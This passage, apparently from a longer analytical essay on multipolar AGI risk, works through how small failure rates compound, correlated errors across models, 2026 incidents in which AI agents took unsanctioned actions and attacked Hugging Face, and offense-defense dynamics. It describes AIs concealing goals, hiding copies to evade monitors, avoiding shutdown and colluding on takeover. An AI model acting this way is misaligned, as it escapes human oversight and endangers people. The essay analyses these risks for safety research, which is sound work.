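An American law could not bind those developers. In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, ABC News reported. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Those treaties suggest that rivals may be willing to accept limits without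 trusting each other, but missiles were much easier to count than improvements in software.

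## How a small failure rate adds up over many systems

Even developers who hold back will probably leave each of their systems with some chance of failing. According to premise 4, some failure is likely when many systems are in use and each has a small chance of failing. A failure here means a system does serious harm its principal did not intend. Whether one such failure could cause an existential catastrophe is a separate question.

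### The compounding formula

Suppose that *n* systems each fail with probability *p*, and that one system's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. Each works with probability 1 − *p*, so they all work with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is very close to e^(−*p*), so the chance is approximately

1 − e^(−*np*)

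The product *np* is the average number of failures. The table shows what happens when *p* is 0.1 per cent.

| Systems | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 693 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

If *n* systems each have an independent probability *p* of failing, and *np* is well below 1, ten times as many systems carry roughly ten times the risk of at least one failure. As *np* grows, the risk rises more slowly, because many of the extra failures happen when another system would have failed anyway. With a thousand systems that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, there is still a 37 per cent chance that none of them fails.

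To keep the chance of any failure among 1,000 systems down to 1 per cent, each system must have a failure chance below about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundredth of that for the systems in the table.

Real systems will differ in how safe they are. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of each system's chance of working. If 999 systems each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing, and one more, from a careless developer, has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure is 10.9 per cent. Making the other 999 perfect would only lower it to 10 per cent. In a field with many developers, the risk may therefore depend more on the least careful developer than on the typical one.

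Running systems for longer increases the risk of failure in the same way as running more of them. If each of *n* systems has a constant hazard *h* per month, the chance of at least one failure within *T* months is 1 − e^(−*nhT*). Ten systems in use for a year are then as risky as one system in use for ten years. If the hazard of all the systems together is 1 per cent a month, the chance of a failure is 11 per cent in one year and 70 per cent in ten. Any constant hazard, however small, makes failure almost certain eventually. But if the hazard is 1 per cent a month in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance levels off at about 21 per cent.

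### What counts as one trial

The formula's result varies widely with what *n* counts. The table below uses the earlier counts of leading companies, their recent models, Anthropic's agents, and the decisions those agents made in a month.

| One trial is | Number of trials | Chance of a failure if each trial has a 0.1% chance | Failure rate that keeps the total to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | 9 | 0.9% | 1 in 900 |
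| A model | 23 | 2.3% | 1 in 2,300 |
| A copy | 30,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 3 million |
| A decision | 1 billion | Almost 100% | 1 in 100 billion |

So saying that "each AGI" has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing means little without specifying the period and whether "AGI" means a model or a copy.

The right way to count trials depends on what causes the failure. If training leaves a model with a hidden goal, each model is one trial, because every copy has the same goal. Running more copies only gives the goal more chances to show. If the failure comes from an unusual combination of instructions and circumstances, each run is a separate trial, even when the instructions are identical, because a model can respond differently each time. If the cause is poor security at a company, each developer is one trial.

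When each run counts as a separate chance of failure, the number of developers hardly matters, because a billion runs give a billion chances whether they use one company's model or five companies' models. Premise 4 therefore makes a multipolar takeoff more dangerous than a unipolar one mainly through failures that start with a model or a developer, unless competition also increases the total number of runs.

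Models of the AI race use different units for risk. In the model by Han and colleagues, each developer faces a single risk of disaster over the whole race, proportional to how often it skips precautions, so a developer that skips them half the time bears half the risk of one that always skips them. Gan splits the hazard into two parts. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given capability in use and builds up with every month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet and builds up with every gain in capability.

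A pause stops only the step hazard. In Gan's main example, the two kinds of hazard contribute equally at full speed, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. Gan stops counting risk when the takeoff ends, assuming that a very capable AI still under control could help align its successors. If it could not, risk would keep accumulating each month after the takeoff.

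### When systems fail together

The compounding formula assumes that systems fail independently. Suppose instead there is a 10 per cent chance that 1,000 systems share a flaw that makes each of them fail 1 per cent of the time, and that none of them fails without it. Each system still has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing overall, the same as before. But the chance of any failure is now 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent, because 90 per cent of the time there is no flaw. If there is one, about ten systems fail.

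The table compares four ways in which 1,000 systems could have the same average failure rate.

| How the systems fail | Chance of any failure | Average number that fail when any do |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10% chance of a flaw that makes each fail 1% of the time | 10% | 10 |
| 1% chance of a flaw that makes each fail 10% of the time | 1% | 100 |
| All together or not at all | 0.1% | 1,000 |

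In every row, the chance of any failure times the average number of failures when there are any equals one. This product is the overall average number of failures, *np*, which is one here whether or not the systems are independent. With *np* fixed, a lower chance of any failure means more failures on average when there are any.

Which case is worse depends on how many systems must fail to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, independent systems are the most dangerous. If it takes ten, independent systems are almost perfectly safe, because the chance that at least ten of 1,000 fail is about one in nine million, compared with 5.4 per cent for systems with the shared flaw in the second row.

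A shared flaw also limits how much adding systems raises the chance of failure. With that flaw, the chance of at least one failure is 6.3 per cent for 100 systems and 10 per cent for both 1,000 and 10,000. Past a certain point, adding systems makes failures larger but no more likely.

By the same reasoning, how much rival developers add to the risk of accidents depends on how different their systems are. Suppose one company runs all 1,000 systems as copies of one model, which has a 10 per cent chance of the flaw. The chance of any failure is 10 per cent. If five companies run 200 copies each, and each company's model has its own independent 10 per cent chance of such a flaw, the chance of any failure rises to 36 per cent, but the average number of systems that fail when any do drops from 10 to 2.7. If the five models are so alike that either all have the flaw or none does, the chance of any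 failure goes back to 10 per cent.

### How different separate systems are

Engineers have tried to get independent failures through N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where a spare part is a good backup because parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not automatically apply to software, where failures come from design mistakes.

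Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

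But the versions did not fail independently. More than one failed on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the 126 or so that independence would predict. On two tests, eight versions failed together. This overlap made failures larger but less frequent. At least one version failed on about 16,500 tests, compared with about 18,800 expected from independent versions with the same failure rates.

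Four of the programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the failures coincided across the two universities as well as within them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Or testing may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones, which would be a worry for AI too if developers all use similar safety tests.

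The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics' statements about it were inaccurate. Even if the exact ratio doesn't carry over to other programs, the experiment shows that separate development does not guarantee independence.

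#### Language models

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

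Having the same developer raised agreement only slightly, by about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, the most accurate models will have the least independent errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some agreement between the models is reasonable, since every model should give a low rank to someone who cannot do the job.

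*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Possible causes include overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and designs. However, some of the models may have seen the answers to some questions in training, which would also make their errors look alike.

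Some of the agreement between models may come from the questions they are asked. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong 68 per cent of the time. If half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each gets 60 per cent of the rest right, this rises to 76 per cent, even though neither model influences the other.

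This is a good reason to be careful about blaming shared training data, but it makes little difference to premise 4. If some situations are hard for every system, the systems will tend to fail in the same situations. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, whose shared failures mattered in practice whatever caused them.

#### Whether AGIs would be alike

Two models that miss the same test questions could still have very different goals, but there are other reasons to expect AGIs to be similarly aligned. Training an AGI will probably cost far more than running one, so most organisations will use copies of an existing model instead of training their own. Those that do train their own will be tempted to copy a method that has already worked. And if developers use their AGIs to help build the next ones, flaws could pass from one generation to the next.

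AGIs could still end up with different goals. Companies adapt the same basic model to different tasks, and that extra training might change the model's goals. Similar methods could also produce different goals by chance. If AGIs do turn out to be alike, a mix of aligned and misaligned AGIs becomes less likely, because nearly all of them would be safe or nearly all would be dangerous.

### What the observed failure rates mean

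In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to its *Incident Report*. The same month, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra was one of the investigators for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

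Putting either rate straight into the compounding formula would be a mistake. AISI's overall rate was 8 per cent, but rates varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had incidents in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 (3 per cent). Five other models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a rate of up to about 6 or 7 per cent.

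The runs were not fully independent either. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions but described them as a few connected behaviours, and some agents used what others had left behind. The Hugging Face agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they worked in teams. Systems that influence each other can therefore fail together even without a shared flaw, so two developers with very different models could have linked failures if their agents are in contact.

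Neither case was a catastrophe. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its incident. It had also given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Premise 4 depends on the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share of misbehaviour that does serious harm. These tests give some idea of the rate for a few models in unusual conditions, but almost no idea of the share that does serious harm.

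#### Estimating rare failures

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before they release it to answer billions. Tests can therefore miss a failure that is almost certain to happen once the model is in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures before they occur.

One method for forecasting rare failures measures the probability that each prompt will make a model misbehave, not just whether it did in a test. This probability can be tiny but is rarely zero. The highest probability among the prompts grows in a regular way as prompts are added, so developers can extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of prompts.

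For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the behaviour (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts has a chance of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. Trying each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

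Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000. When they tested whether people could get dangerous information out of a model, 86 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Predictions of the highest probability of such a choice were off by about 5 percentage points on average. The error was about 14 points when the model had not favoured the bad choice for any prompt in the small sample, which is when a forecast is most useful.

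They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause the behaviour. This is an example of compounding in a real model, where *p* differs for each prompt.

Jones and colleagues tested the method only on sets of prompts up to a thousand times as large as the sample, while real use may be millions of times as large. The questions about power and survival were multiple choice, so the answers may not match what a model would do when acting freely. Most importantly for AGI, the method assumes that the prompts in real use are like those in the test. A system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power would break that assumption, because no test would offer it a real chance.

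### If early failures teach

The compounding formula uses the same *p* for every trial, but in practice developers investigate failures and fix their causes, so *p* should fall over time. If *p* falls fast enough, the total risk can stay modest even over a very long period, as the earlier example of a halving hazard showed.

A shared flaw makes learning easier in one way, because a single fix can protect every copy, whereas a fix for an independent flaw protects only one system. Take the example in which there is a 10 per cent chance that 1,000 systems share a flaw that makes each fail 1 per cent of the time. If developers release only 100 of them first, a flaw that exists has a 63 per cent chance of being revealed by at least one failure. The chance that the flaw reaches the other 900 falls from 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent. Releasing 300 first would reduce the chance of it reaching the rest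 to 0.5 per cent.

This only works if the systems fail openly and people survive the first failures, notice them and wait for a fix. A race makes waiting less attractive. Misaligned AGIs that concealed their goals could all behave well through any trial release and then act on those goals at the same time, and more careful testing of the same kind wouldn't help.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After the July incidents, companies paused some work and AISI tightened its own security. But in September AISI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. One model is not enough to establish a trend, and a more capable model may be able to take more kinds of unsanctioned actions. Still, the result shows that *p* does not automatically fall with each new generation. Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning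 shot and said it might be the last one.

### If the failure rate is near zero or near one

A more basic objection is that nobody knows *p* for an AGI. Testing cannot show that *p* is low enough if the required rate is very low. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials, a developer would need to see about 300,000 trials in a row without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written at NASA, similarly argues that testing cannot feasibly establish the extremely low failure rates needed in software that people's lives depend on, and that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at those rates either.

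If *p* is close to zero or one, the number of developers matters much less. The table gives the chance that at least one developer's AGI fails, assuming the failures are independent.

| Chance that each developer's AGI fails | One developer | Five developers | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 31 |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 53 |
| 90% | 90% | Over 99.9% | 10 |

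Someone who expects alignment to be easy can therefore accept the arithmetic and still not worry much about five developers, while someone who expects it to be nearly impossible with current methods will think even one is too many. Extra developers add the most risk if alignment is difficult but possible, so that some developers succeed and others fail.

Uncertainty about *p* affects the calculation in the same way as a shared flaw. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that alignment is easy and no system will fail, and a 10 per cent chance that it is harder and each system has a 1 per cent chance of failing. Their average estimate of *p* is 0.1 per cent. Putting that average into the compounding formula for 1,000 systems would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, but their beliefs imply only 10 per cent. In the most extreme case, someone who thinks it equally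 likely that every AGI will fail and that none will should put the chance of at least one failure at 50 per cent, whether there is one AGI or a million.

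## Whether one failed system is enough

Even if at least one of a thousand systems is almost certain to fail, a catastrophe may still be unlikely. The risk depends on how many systems must fail before the harm is irreversible, and on whether the working systems can stop the failed ones. According to Premise 5, one or a few failures can be enough for a catastrophe.

### How individual safety adds up

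Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied a similar question about public goods, such as sea walls, which protect people whether or not they have paid. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out that it can also equal the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, or the largest, as when any one person's success secures the benefit for all.

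Under a weakest-link rule, everyone is only as safe as the least safe AGI, so one failure causes a catastrophe. Under a best-shot rule, one sound AGI can protect everyone, so a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Under a threshold rule, a catastrophe happens once a particular number of them fail, more than one but fewer than all.

Suppose each of 20 AGIs has a 5 per cent chance of failing. One column of the table gives the chance of catastrophe if they fail independently. The other includes a 1 per cent chance of a shared flaw that makes all 20 fail together, but keeps each system's overall chance of failing at 5 per cent.

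| Failures it takes to cause a catastrophe | Independent systems | 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest link) | 64% | 57% |
| 2 | 26% | 20% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 11 (a majority) | 1 in 1.9 billion | 1% |
| 20 (best shot) | 1 in 10²⁶ | 1% |

If a majority of systems has to fail, the risk is extremely low when they fail independently, but even a small chance of a shared flaw raises it by a factor of nearly 20 million. That chance makes little difference to the risk if one failure is enough.

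The number of failed systems is only a rough guide to the danger, because some systems will have far more computing power than others. Suppose five developers' AGIs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, and a catastrophe requires the failed ones to hold more than half of all AI computing power. If the shares are equal, at least three must fail, which has about a 0.1 per cent chance. If one developer's AGI holds 60 per cent, its failure alone is enough, and the chance rises to 5 per cent.

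Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on a threshold when they argue that many AGIs are safer than one. They imagine that each new AGI has only a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeated all the others, there would be a 10 per cent chance that it was aligned. If many survived, about a tenth would be aligned, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could survive as long as these formed a critical mass. The chance of reaching that mass depends heavily on how large it has to be. Among 100 independent AGIs, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98 per cent, while the chance that at least 20 are is about 0.2 per cent.

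#### Who pays for protection

Developers also have different reasons to contribute to safety under the weakest-link and best-shot rules. Suppose that protection from rogue AGIs is worth 10 to each of five developers, and that contributing costs a developer 4. If protection requires all five to contribute, they are in a five-player assurance game. A developer that sees the other four contributing will contribute too, because it gets 10 for 4. If any of the others refuses, the developer's contribution is wasted.

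If one contribution is enough to protect all five developers, each would rather wait for another to make it. If contributing costs 12 instead of 4, no developer will contribute alone, even though protection is worth 50 to the group.

Hirshleifer accordingly found that, compared with ordinary summing, people neglect a public good less under a weakest-link rule and more under a best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with participants who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

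Developers may therefore neglect a shared defence even more than they neglect the safety of their own systems. But these findings concern public goods in general, without a prize for finishing first. Such a prize could make a developer careless even if it knew that one weak link would be fatal.

### Attack against defence

The weakest-link rule applies if a failed AGI can do irreparable harm before anyone stops it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom illustrates how a technology could make this possible by imagining that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's scenario, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long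 or confiscate every piece of glass. Sooner or later, people would destroy cities for extortion, revenge or just to see what would happen.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would also destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

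A misaligned AGI could be part of that residual. The more an attack destroys, the less easy it has to be for the world to be vulnerable. If each attack destroyed one city, many attackers would have to succeed before civilisation was in danger, but if a single attack could kill everyone, the world would be vulnerable even if very few systems were capable of it.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so his hypothesis could be true even if premise 5 is false. He mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but does not adopt it as his main definition.

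The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, he writes that he has not yet seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also warns against basing policy on extreme cases. His first point is somewhat persuasive, because a long-running trend should appear in the data. But we cannot tell from records of human attacks what an AGI could do if nothing like it has existed before.

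#### The attacker chooses the method

Even if defence has the advantage in most domains, an attacker can look for one where it does not. Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, quotes an argument by Eli Tyre that conflict between powerful AIs will move towards methods that favour attack or superior intelligence, and that are cheap or easy to hide. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls a similar idea the "single domain theorem". If winning in one domain is enough for a takeover, an attacker that can win there can take over however strong the defence is elsewhere.

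Defenders can improve their odds with several layers of protection. If two independent safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attacks, only 1 per cent get past both. But defenders need those safeguards in every domain. If an attacker tries five domains, each with two such safeguards, its chance of getting through at least once is 4.9 per cent. A third safeguard in each domain would reduce this to 0.5 per cent. These figures assume that a system able to defeat one safeguard is no more likely than any other attacker to defeat the next, which is doubtful for a very capable AGI.

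The same essay describes an imaginary case in which the layers of defence work. A logistics AI passes its alignment tests while concealing a goal of increasing its own control. It hides copies of itself in other systems and breaks into machinery at partner companies' warehouses. Security software detects unusual network traffic, and a separate monitor detects the excessive computing power the AI is using to copy itself. People cut it off from the network before it can do serious harm. The defence succeeds partly because the AI expands slowly and leaves traces. A sudden attack on power grids or banks would give the monitors much less time.

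An AGI might attack suddenly even with poor odds. The essay cites Toby Ord's point that a model due to be replaced within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning. The first attempts might then come from systems too weak to succeed, which would warn people, though each attempt would still carry some risk.

#### Defenders have to obey the law

An aligned AGI that serves a company can do only what the company may legally do. It may defend the company's own computers but usually may not break into someone else's to disable a dangerous system. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI working for the police would have wider powers, but only inside its own country and perhaps only after the other system had broken a law. An AI working for an army could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war.

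A rogue system can steal money, break into data centres and manipulate people without waiting for permission. But some of these crimes could expose it, and defenders have legal access to money, staff, official communications and help from the authorities. Governments could also give defenders more powers, though an AI with broad permission to disable other people's systems would itself be dangerous. The essay concludes that the overall balance between attack and defence is uncertain.

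#### Computers and biology

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that AI can carry out successful cyberattacks on at least some ordinary companies. But people were able to investigate the break-in and respond. AI can also speed up the search for security flaws, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this search may eventually give defenders the advantage.

Biology looks worse for defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates the present balance as strongly favouring attack, though it calls all its ratings speculative. A pathogen spreads by itself, whereas people have to make a vaccine and deliver it to everyone who needs it. Defenders could monitor for new diseases, design vaccines faster and check orders for synthetic DNA. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA as a service, instead of everyone being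 able to buy a machine to make it. This would help because even a brilliant AGI needs physical materials and equipment to produce a pathogen.

Killing every person would be harder than killing a great many. An AGI that wanted to survive would also need power stations, chips and repairs after people were gone, so it would have to build or take over a robotic economy first. That could take long enough for others to notice. But an AGI that did not care about its own future, or could rebuild from a small remnant of civilisation, could skip this step.

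### Careless rivals and hostile owners

A developer that has made its own AGI safe is still at risk from other developers' AGI, so it also has to protect the world from less careful developers. It could do this by sharing its safety methods, helping to fix weak computer systems, or persuading governments to find and stop dangerous projects.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that if AGI good enough for science and engineering spreads widely, everyone will die, given certain other premises about how such systems behave. It holds that most goals would give an AGI a reason to kill all humans if it found an easy and reliable enough way. On this view, if building an AGI makes sense at all, its developer should use it to stop others from destroying the world, a step called a pivotal act.

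Other AGIs can affect how easily and reliably a misaligned AGI could kill everyone. If aligned systems guarded the likely targets and watched for attacks, a misaligned AGI might have a motive to attack but no good opportunity. The argument that one failed system is enough therefore also requires a reason to think that attacking would remain easy despite many capable defenders.

Herd argues that AGIs that do exactly what their owners want are also dangerous. He expects the first AGIs to follow human instructions, partly because the people in charge like power and partly because obedience may be easier to achieve than good values. If many people own AGIs that can improve themselves, one owner may order an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, become more intelligent and take over. Herd thinks the first owner to try this would probably win.

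In this scenario the owner chooses to attack, so better alignment cannot prevent the failure and might make the attack more reliable. The number of owners therefore matters more than the number of copies each runs. Herd thinks humanity could survive for a time if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems, as it has survived with nine nuclear-armed states. He does not expect this to last indefinitely unless the systems invent ways to cooperate that people have not thought of. He hopes the first governments with AGI will agree to stop its spread, enforce the agreement with their own AGIs and share the benefits.

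According to Herd, the researcher Steve Byrnes reaches similar conclusions through a different argument. Byrnes focuses on misaligned AGIs that attack before society has strengthened its defences, especially by setting off a full nuclear war. Herd thinks this is less likely than an attack ordered by a person, because he expects that AGIs will mostly obey people and that the first groups to have them will avoid apocalyptic attacks.

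Herd's scenario works only if an AGI can build up enough power in secret. Factories need materials, electricity and chips, all of which leave evidence. Herd suggests hiding the factories underground or far from Earth, but moving there takes resources too. The hidden AGI would also have to outgrow rivals that started with far more resources and were improving themselves at the same time.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

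The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that aligned systems can match whatever a misaligned one does to gain influence. The name comes from the theory of games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

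The advantage of aligned AGI systems is that they start with most of the resources. Suppose a rogue AGI has 1 per cent of all AI resources. If it doubles its resources every six months and everyone else doubles theirs every year, it will have as much as everyone else combined after about six and a half years. If everyone else can also double theirs every six months, the rogue AGI stays at 1 per cent.

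The assumption is only that, for any strategy that would gain influence for the rogue, the aligned systems have one that works equally well for the people they serve, even if it involves different actions. If this is true, then when a system with 1 per cent of the resources fails, humanity loses roughly 1 per cent of its influence over the future. One such failure would not be enough for an existential catastrophe, and premise 5 would be wrong on this point.

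#### Sudden attacks

A war can break the assumption because the two sides have different things to lose. A rogue AGI might release a pathogen that kills people but leaves software unharmed, and releasing one in return would not help the defenders. They have to protect people and the farms, water and air that people depend on, while the rogue AGI might need only a few data centres to survive.

Attack and defence also take different kinds of work. Finding one flaw in an operating system is very different from proving that it has none. The original argument about games relies on both players having the same moves, but if one player has a first strike that nobody can block, the defender may have no equally good move.

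The aligned systems could prepare before an attack begins. With 99 per cent of the resources, they could strengthen computer networks, stockpile medical supplies and look for hidden factories. Whether these preparations would work depends on the balance between attack and defence.

#### Gradual losses

Aligned systems could also lose influence slowly. They may be less capable if making an AI safe also makes it slower or more expensive. Their owners may spend money instead of reinvesting it, while a rogue AGI may care only about power in the distant future. Suppose the rogue's resources double every year and everyone else's grow by 50 per cent. Starting from 1 per cent of all resources, the rogue would have as much as everyone else combined in about 16 years.

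People might also give resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, or make bad decisions that an obedient AI would carry out. One reply is that people could ask their AIs to gather money, knowledge and other flexible forms of influence, keep that influence under their owners' control, and leave decisions about its final use until later. An AI can do this without knowing exactly what its owner will eventually want. But an owner who does not understand the AI's strategy may be unable to tell whether they are still in control.

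The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a problem that would remain even if all of this worked. Good values, such as concern for beauty or for preventing suffering, may be less competitive in the long run than "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake. Those who hold good values might have to choose between giving them up, losing ground, and controlling their competitors. A small failure could therefore grow over time if the failed system's goals were more competitive, even though it would not be fatal at once.

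If people's share of resources shrinks gradually, they have years to notice and change course, but a successful first strike leaves them no chance to respond. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore gives more reason to expect people to survive a slow contest for resources than a sudden attack.

### Making defence stronger

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence, an approach he calls d/acc. If defence became easier than attack, the world could tolerate more failures without placing everything under one authority. People would also need less agreement about which AI developers to trust.

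In the earlier example from the Polarity Problem model, a 30-day attack succeeded because the second AGI's defence was not ready until day 59. If people had already strengthened the likely targets so that the attack took 60 days, the defence would have been ready just in time.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that AI safety researchers may have little to add here, because cybersecurity and biosecurity are established fields that will use AI anyway when it helps them. This is probably true of products that companies can sell, but it is less convincing for defences that protect everyone, such as disease monitoring, since no single buyer receives most of the benefit. Many defensive tools can also help attackers. Someone who wants to exploit software flaws can use the same program that a company uses to find and fix them, so it matters who gets the program first and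 how quickly defenders install the fixes.

The essay also considers letting aligned AIs fill as many roles in the economy as possible, which would leave a rogue AI fewer ways to earn money. It points out that this would not prevent theft, and that a rogue AI might not need much money to take over.

### AIs as checks on other AIs

Aligned AGIs can watch for rogue ones, and even misaligned AGIs may have reasons to stop each other. If a system with incompatible goals took over, the others would lose their chance to reach their own goals, so they might side with humanity against it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humans in such a world to small states, which can gain influence by joining coalitions.

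But AIs could also join together against people. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs would not need to be much more intelligent than humans to be dangerous. If they outnumbered humans and had more resources, they could gain the advantage by coordinating. A large population of AIs therefore protects people only if enough of them will not take part.

Suppose ten misaligned AGIs plan a takeover that has a 50 per cent chance of success, after which they would share control equally. If their goals differ, each has an expected share of 5 per cent. An AGI would do better to reveal the plan if it were offered something worth more than that share, perhaps resources or freedom to pursue its goal. If all ten have the same goal, they do not need to divide control, because they would all use it the same way. The plan is then worth 50 per cent of total control to each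 AGI, so the reward for informing would have to be ten times as large.

Copies of a single model may be poor guards for one another even when they are excellent at detecting misbehaviour. Models from different developers should be better guards if their goals are really different, they believe people would keep a promise to reward them for reporting misbehaviour, and people have some way to check that an accusation is true. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests monitoring or cutting the channels through which AIs communicate. This would make it harder for them to agree on a plan, but also harder to cooperate on useful work.

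There is little evidence on what AGIs would do, because current models are less capable and usually work on tasks that people have set. Current models can cooperate in ways that nobody authorised, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part, but this does not mean that they tried to stop the attack. The agents also came from one developer, so the episode is very little evidence of how a rival's model would have behaved. Developers could test this by giving models from several companies a shared task in which one model starts to misbehave, and recording whether the others report it, ignore it or join in.

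## How systems that work as intended can fail together

According to premise 6, even systems that do what their principals intend can interact disastrously. This could happen in a war between their principals, or through ordinary competition that pushes people aside until they can no longer look after themselves. Andrew Critch's stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* are mostly about competition.

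### Processes that continue whoever takes part

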